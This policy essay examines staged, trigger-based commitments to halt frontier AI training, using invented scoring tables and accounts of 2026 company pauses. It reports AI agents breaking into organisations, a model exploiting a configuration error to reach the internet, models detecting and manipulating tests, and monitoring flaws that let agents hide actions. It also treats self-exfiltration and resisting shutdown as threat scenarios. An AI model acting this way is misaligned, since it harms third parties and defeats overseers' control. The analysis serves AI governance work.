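A government that is unsure about a halt or a training cap can prepare one without imposing it. It could register chips, train inspectors, pass the necessary laws and negotiate a treaty. It could also promise to stop large training runs if an agreed warning sign appears. Such a staged commitment works only if the warning comes early enough and the government keeps its promise.

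### How an adaptive plan works

Unlike most plans, an adaptive plan ties actions to events instead of dates. In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel describes this as a move to "planning conditional on observed developments". Analysts work out which actions suit which futures, and planners then watch for signs of which future is arriving.

A signpost is a measurement that planners watch, and a trigger is the value at which they act. A flood planner might track the sea level at a tide gauge and start building once it has risen 30 centimetres. An AI planner might track the share of AI research that AI systems can do without help, and act when it reaches half.

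Planners also need to know each action's lead time, from the decision until it takes effect, and when each pathway closes. A pathway is a sequence of actions, and it closes when one of them is no longer possible. For example, the pathway to a flood barrier closes if builders cover the land reserved for it, and the pathway to a halt would close if an AI system learned to resist being shut down.

Let t be the time at which the signpost reaches its trigger, d the time people need to notice and confirm this, L the lead time of the action, and T the time at which the harm becomes irreversible. The plan works if

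t + d + L ≤ T.

The trigger must therefore fire early enough to leave time to confirm the evidence and carry out the move before the harm becomes irreversible. London's flood planners could meet this condition because the sea rises slowly. For AI, nobody knows when the harm would become irreversible, so planners have to set the trigger from an estimate and move it when the estimate changes.

Adaptive plans can attract people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI progress will stall expects the trigger never to fire, and so expects to pay only for the preparations. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that parties who cannot agree on probabilities can still tell each other how they would respond to new evidence.

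### The staged option in the worked table

Suppose the staged plan consists of the no-regret package, preparations for a halt, and a promise to impose it on a trigger.

| Invented scores | No-regret package | Halt agreement | Staged commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 82 | 60 | 78 |
| **Fast progress, control solved** | 100 | 55 | 90 |
| **Fast progress, control unsolved** | 10 | 70 | 55 |
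| **Fast progress, control unsolved, rival evades any agreement** | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| **Largest regret** | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| **Worst score** | 8 | 15 | 12 |

The staged plan loses a few points in the first two scenarios, because governments pay for inspectors and may act on a false alarm. In the third it scores 15 points less than an immediate halt, because developers get closer to the danger before they stop. Its largest regret is 15, compared with 45 for the halt. The halt still does better on maximin, because its lowest score is 15 and the staged plan's is 12.

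The staged plan also does well on expected value across a wide range of views about how likely each scenario is. If the first two scenarios are equally likely, and so are the last two, the staged plan has the highest expected score when the last two have a combined probability of about 22% to 75%. Below that range the package is better, and above it the immediate halt is.

These results depend on the staged plan's score of 55 in the third scenario. If the trigger fires late and that score falls below 25, the staged plan's largest regret rises above 45 and the immediate halt again does best on regret. If the trigger fires so late that the score is only 10, the same as the package's, the staged plan no longer has the highest expected score at any of those probabilities. The case for halting at once is therefore strong if people would notice the danger too late or if governments would take too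 long to act on it.

Halting too early is a less serious mistake than halting too late. If a false alarm causes a full halt in the second scenario, the staged plan's score there falls towards the halt's 55 and its regret rises towards 45, about the same as if governments had halted at once. If the trigger misses the danger in the third scenario, the regret is 60. This favours setting the trigger early, although Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

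### How early is early enough?

If a dangerous ability grows at a steady rate and doubles every D months, the trigger has to sit at or below this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−(d + L)/D).

The table shows the result for two invented growth rates.

| Time needed to confirm the evidence and impose a halt | Ability doubles every 8 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| **24 months** | 12.5% | 1.6% |
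| **12 months** | 35% | 12.5% |
| **4 months** | 71% | 50% |

At the faster rate, a government that needs two years to act would have to start when systems had less than a sixtieth of the dangerous ability. Such systems might look harmless, and the trigger would probably fire in many futures where the danger never arrived. A government that had cut its response time to four months could wait until systems had half the dangerous ability, when the evidence would be much better. Preparation therefore adds quasi-option value by letting governments learn more before they have to choose.

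The growth rate may rise. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that a study published in November 2026 by the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If AI speeds up AI research further, a trigger set for the old rate will fire too late.

There may not be enough time after a warning to build the means for a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, gives an example in which developers need 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and Russia took nearly two years to bring New START into force after they began talks in 2009, despite decades of experience inspecting each other's weapons. If governments waited for fully automated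 coding before opening talks on a halt, they might finish after the more dangerous systems had arrived.

### Whether tests can give the warning

Anthropic has tried this kind of trigger for longer than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, relied on if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed a set capability threshold, such as being able to help people make dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act.

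The thresholds were far more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because a model that answers questions well may be little help to someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results are ready.

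Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards in May 2025 despite the doubt. They weren't too burdensome, and it could introduce them alone. But it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to act. Ambiguous evidence may therefore be enough to trigger a precaution that imposes little burden, but far too weak for an international halt.

A model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. The signpost would then understate the danger when it was greatest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Companies also have a motive to cheat, since a low score could spare them a restriction. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and by reviewing the company's research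 records.

People can disagree about whether even a numerical trigger has been met. In February 2026, Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR's finding of a nearly twofold speed-up may not be comparable with that threshold, because progress without AI's help may now be faster or slower than it was in those years.

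OpenAI has proposed basing thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

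A cruder trigger may work better than a more accurate one that people dispute. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a shared disaster by contributing enough money. When they did not know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it. Governments might do better with an exact limit on computing power, which inspectors can measure, even though it tracks danger only roughly. They could also use incidents as triggers, since a serious break-in is hard to deny, but this works poorly for a danger whose first clear instance may be irreversible.

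### Building the capacity to halt

AI Futures Project claims that the US government could make companies slow down today with "essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. It suggests starting with a temporary pause. During the pause, companies could keep earning money by running existing models for customers, but they would have to use all their computing power for this, leaving none for training.

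That crude measure would give officials time to set up better ones. They could require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. Alternatively, they could bar companies from using models less than nine months old to do AI research. The most ambitious option is a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by independent assessors with access to the companies. This would need the most preparation, and companies might find a badly run version easy to manipulate.

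A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's post objected that no law lets anyone impose such a pause, and that Congress would take too long to pass one. If so, securing legal authority could take longer than any technical preparation. Amodei also criticizes the slowness of political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. A legislature can act in advance by passing a law that takes effect only when the trigger is met.

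Governments and companies also need plans for what to do if the trigger fails. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what to do when it fails, although even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. A model might copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself. Current policies have no explicit trigger for that case, and the people responsible might first discuss it with each other during the emergency.

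Mengesha proposes a public registry to prevent this. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it, and what resources they had set aside. Officials could then find gaps before a crisis, such as a company's emergency plan that relied on a cloud provider shutting down servers when the provider planned to wait for a court order.

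Pandemic planning offers a precedent. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even when the evidence is uncertain, so that everyone learns of the threat at the same time. AI regulators may have to build a similar system before the first disaster, without the decades that health agencies had.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, does not include that pledge.

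The company's main reason was that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of the thresholds and political opposition to regulation. Some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might be impossible for a company to build alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

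Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and the rest carried on, had not yet arisen when it gave up the pledge. It replaced the pledge with safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and promised regular reports on risk. It also kept some stronger commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

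*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic who defends the change, notes that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic changed its requirements when they became inconvenient and was basically giving up on hard commitments. Both points can be true. If a company can rewrite its own trigger, the trigger will be weakest when acting on it would hurt the company most.

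Softer goals have had some success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. But meeting that goal did not require the company to stop doing anything.

### The pauses of 2026

Several developers stopped some of their work later in the year, usually after something had gone wrong. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

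A capability threshold contributed to another stoppage. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Without waiting for certainty, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). But it began releasing the model to selected customers less than a month later, so the threshold led to more safeguards rather than a long halt.

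Anthropic also had incidents to respond to. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it disclosed on 30 July that its review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

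In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

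METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

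On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, including some about unauthorised behaviour. Shelving that model did not stop OpenAI from working on others, and it resumed frontier training three days later.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. This latest delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused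 the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The delay covers only some of Anthropic's work. Smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company had gone public on 19 November, so it now also has to satisfy shareholders.

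These episodes show that AI companies are willing to stop for days or weeks at real expense. Anthropic did so nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which suggests that managers' judgement can matter more than a written pledge. But the companies chose when to stop and restart. A halt lasting years would cost them far more, and nothing they did in 2026 shows that they would accept it.

### Preparing to act, or putting it off

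Supporters of a staged plan cite the events of 2026 as evidence that preparation is the robust choice. Companies found serious weaknesses while they were paused, and Anthropic used the delay to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Governments that already had inspectors and legal authority in place could respond to the next incident within weeks. If no further danger appeared, they would have lost little by preparing.

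Sceptics can argue from the same events that preparation is a way of never acting. Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous when models approached them, and Anthropic replaced its pledge with goals it could meet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that Anthropic could not do so and then stop.

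The staged plan's advantage in the worked table depends on governments keeping their promise to impose the halt. If they make all the preparations but never impose it, the plan scores 78, 90, 10 and 8, which is no better than the no-regret package in any scenario and worse in two. The preparations would then be wasted unless a later government used them.

The plan can also fall short if governments keep their promise only some of the time. Suppose the evidence has a 60% chance of arriving in time, and governments then have a 50% chance of acting on it. The plan works 30% of the time, so its average score in the third scenario is 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 10 = 23.5. That is below 25, so if we use this average in the table, the immediate halt has the lower maximum regret. The halt would also have the lower maximum regret if we entered the failed trigger as a separate scenario, however unlikely the failure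 was.

One way to tell preparation from postponement is to check whether the lead time is getting shorter. If a government needed two years to impose a halt and now needs six months, it has made progress, even if it has not used the power. A government that still needs two years after a year of meetings has only delayed.

### What would make the promise binding

A binding trigger needs a stated threshold and someone other than the developer to decide when a model has reached it. OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposes that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, but does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release, and argues that only a law can make every company comply.

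Outside evaluators can help only if they have enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give them the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that the access has fallen short, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A company that controls evaluators' access can also limit what they learn about whether a trigger has been met.

The default also matters. When the evidence is in doubt, a halt is more likely to go ahead if it starts automatically after the trigger fires and officials have to vote to lift it than if they have to vote to impose it. A government could limit the harm from a false alarm by making the first stage last 60 days and requiring stronger evidence to extend it.

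Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their declared triggers were met. The bond would have to be large, because a company that expects to earn billions from a few months' lead would accept losing a few million. Companies will probably resist, since vague promises leave managers free to respond to competitors.

A developer would give up less if its promise to stop depended on its rivals stopping too. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A trigger that stopped every leading developer at once would remove much of that disadvantage. It would also require a way to verify that they had all stopped, which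 between countries means having inspectors monitor the chips.

Governments cannot bind themselves completely, because a legislature can repeal its own laws and a state can leave a treaty. But they can make backing out slower and more embarrassing by requiring a public vote, a long notice period and an explanation of what has changed. The notice period should be longer than a developer would need to train a dangerous system. Otherwise a government could withdraw and let the training finish before anyone could respond.
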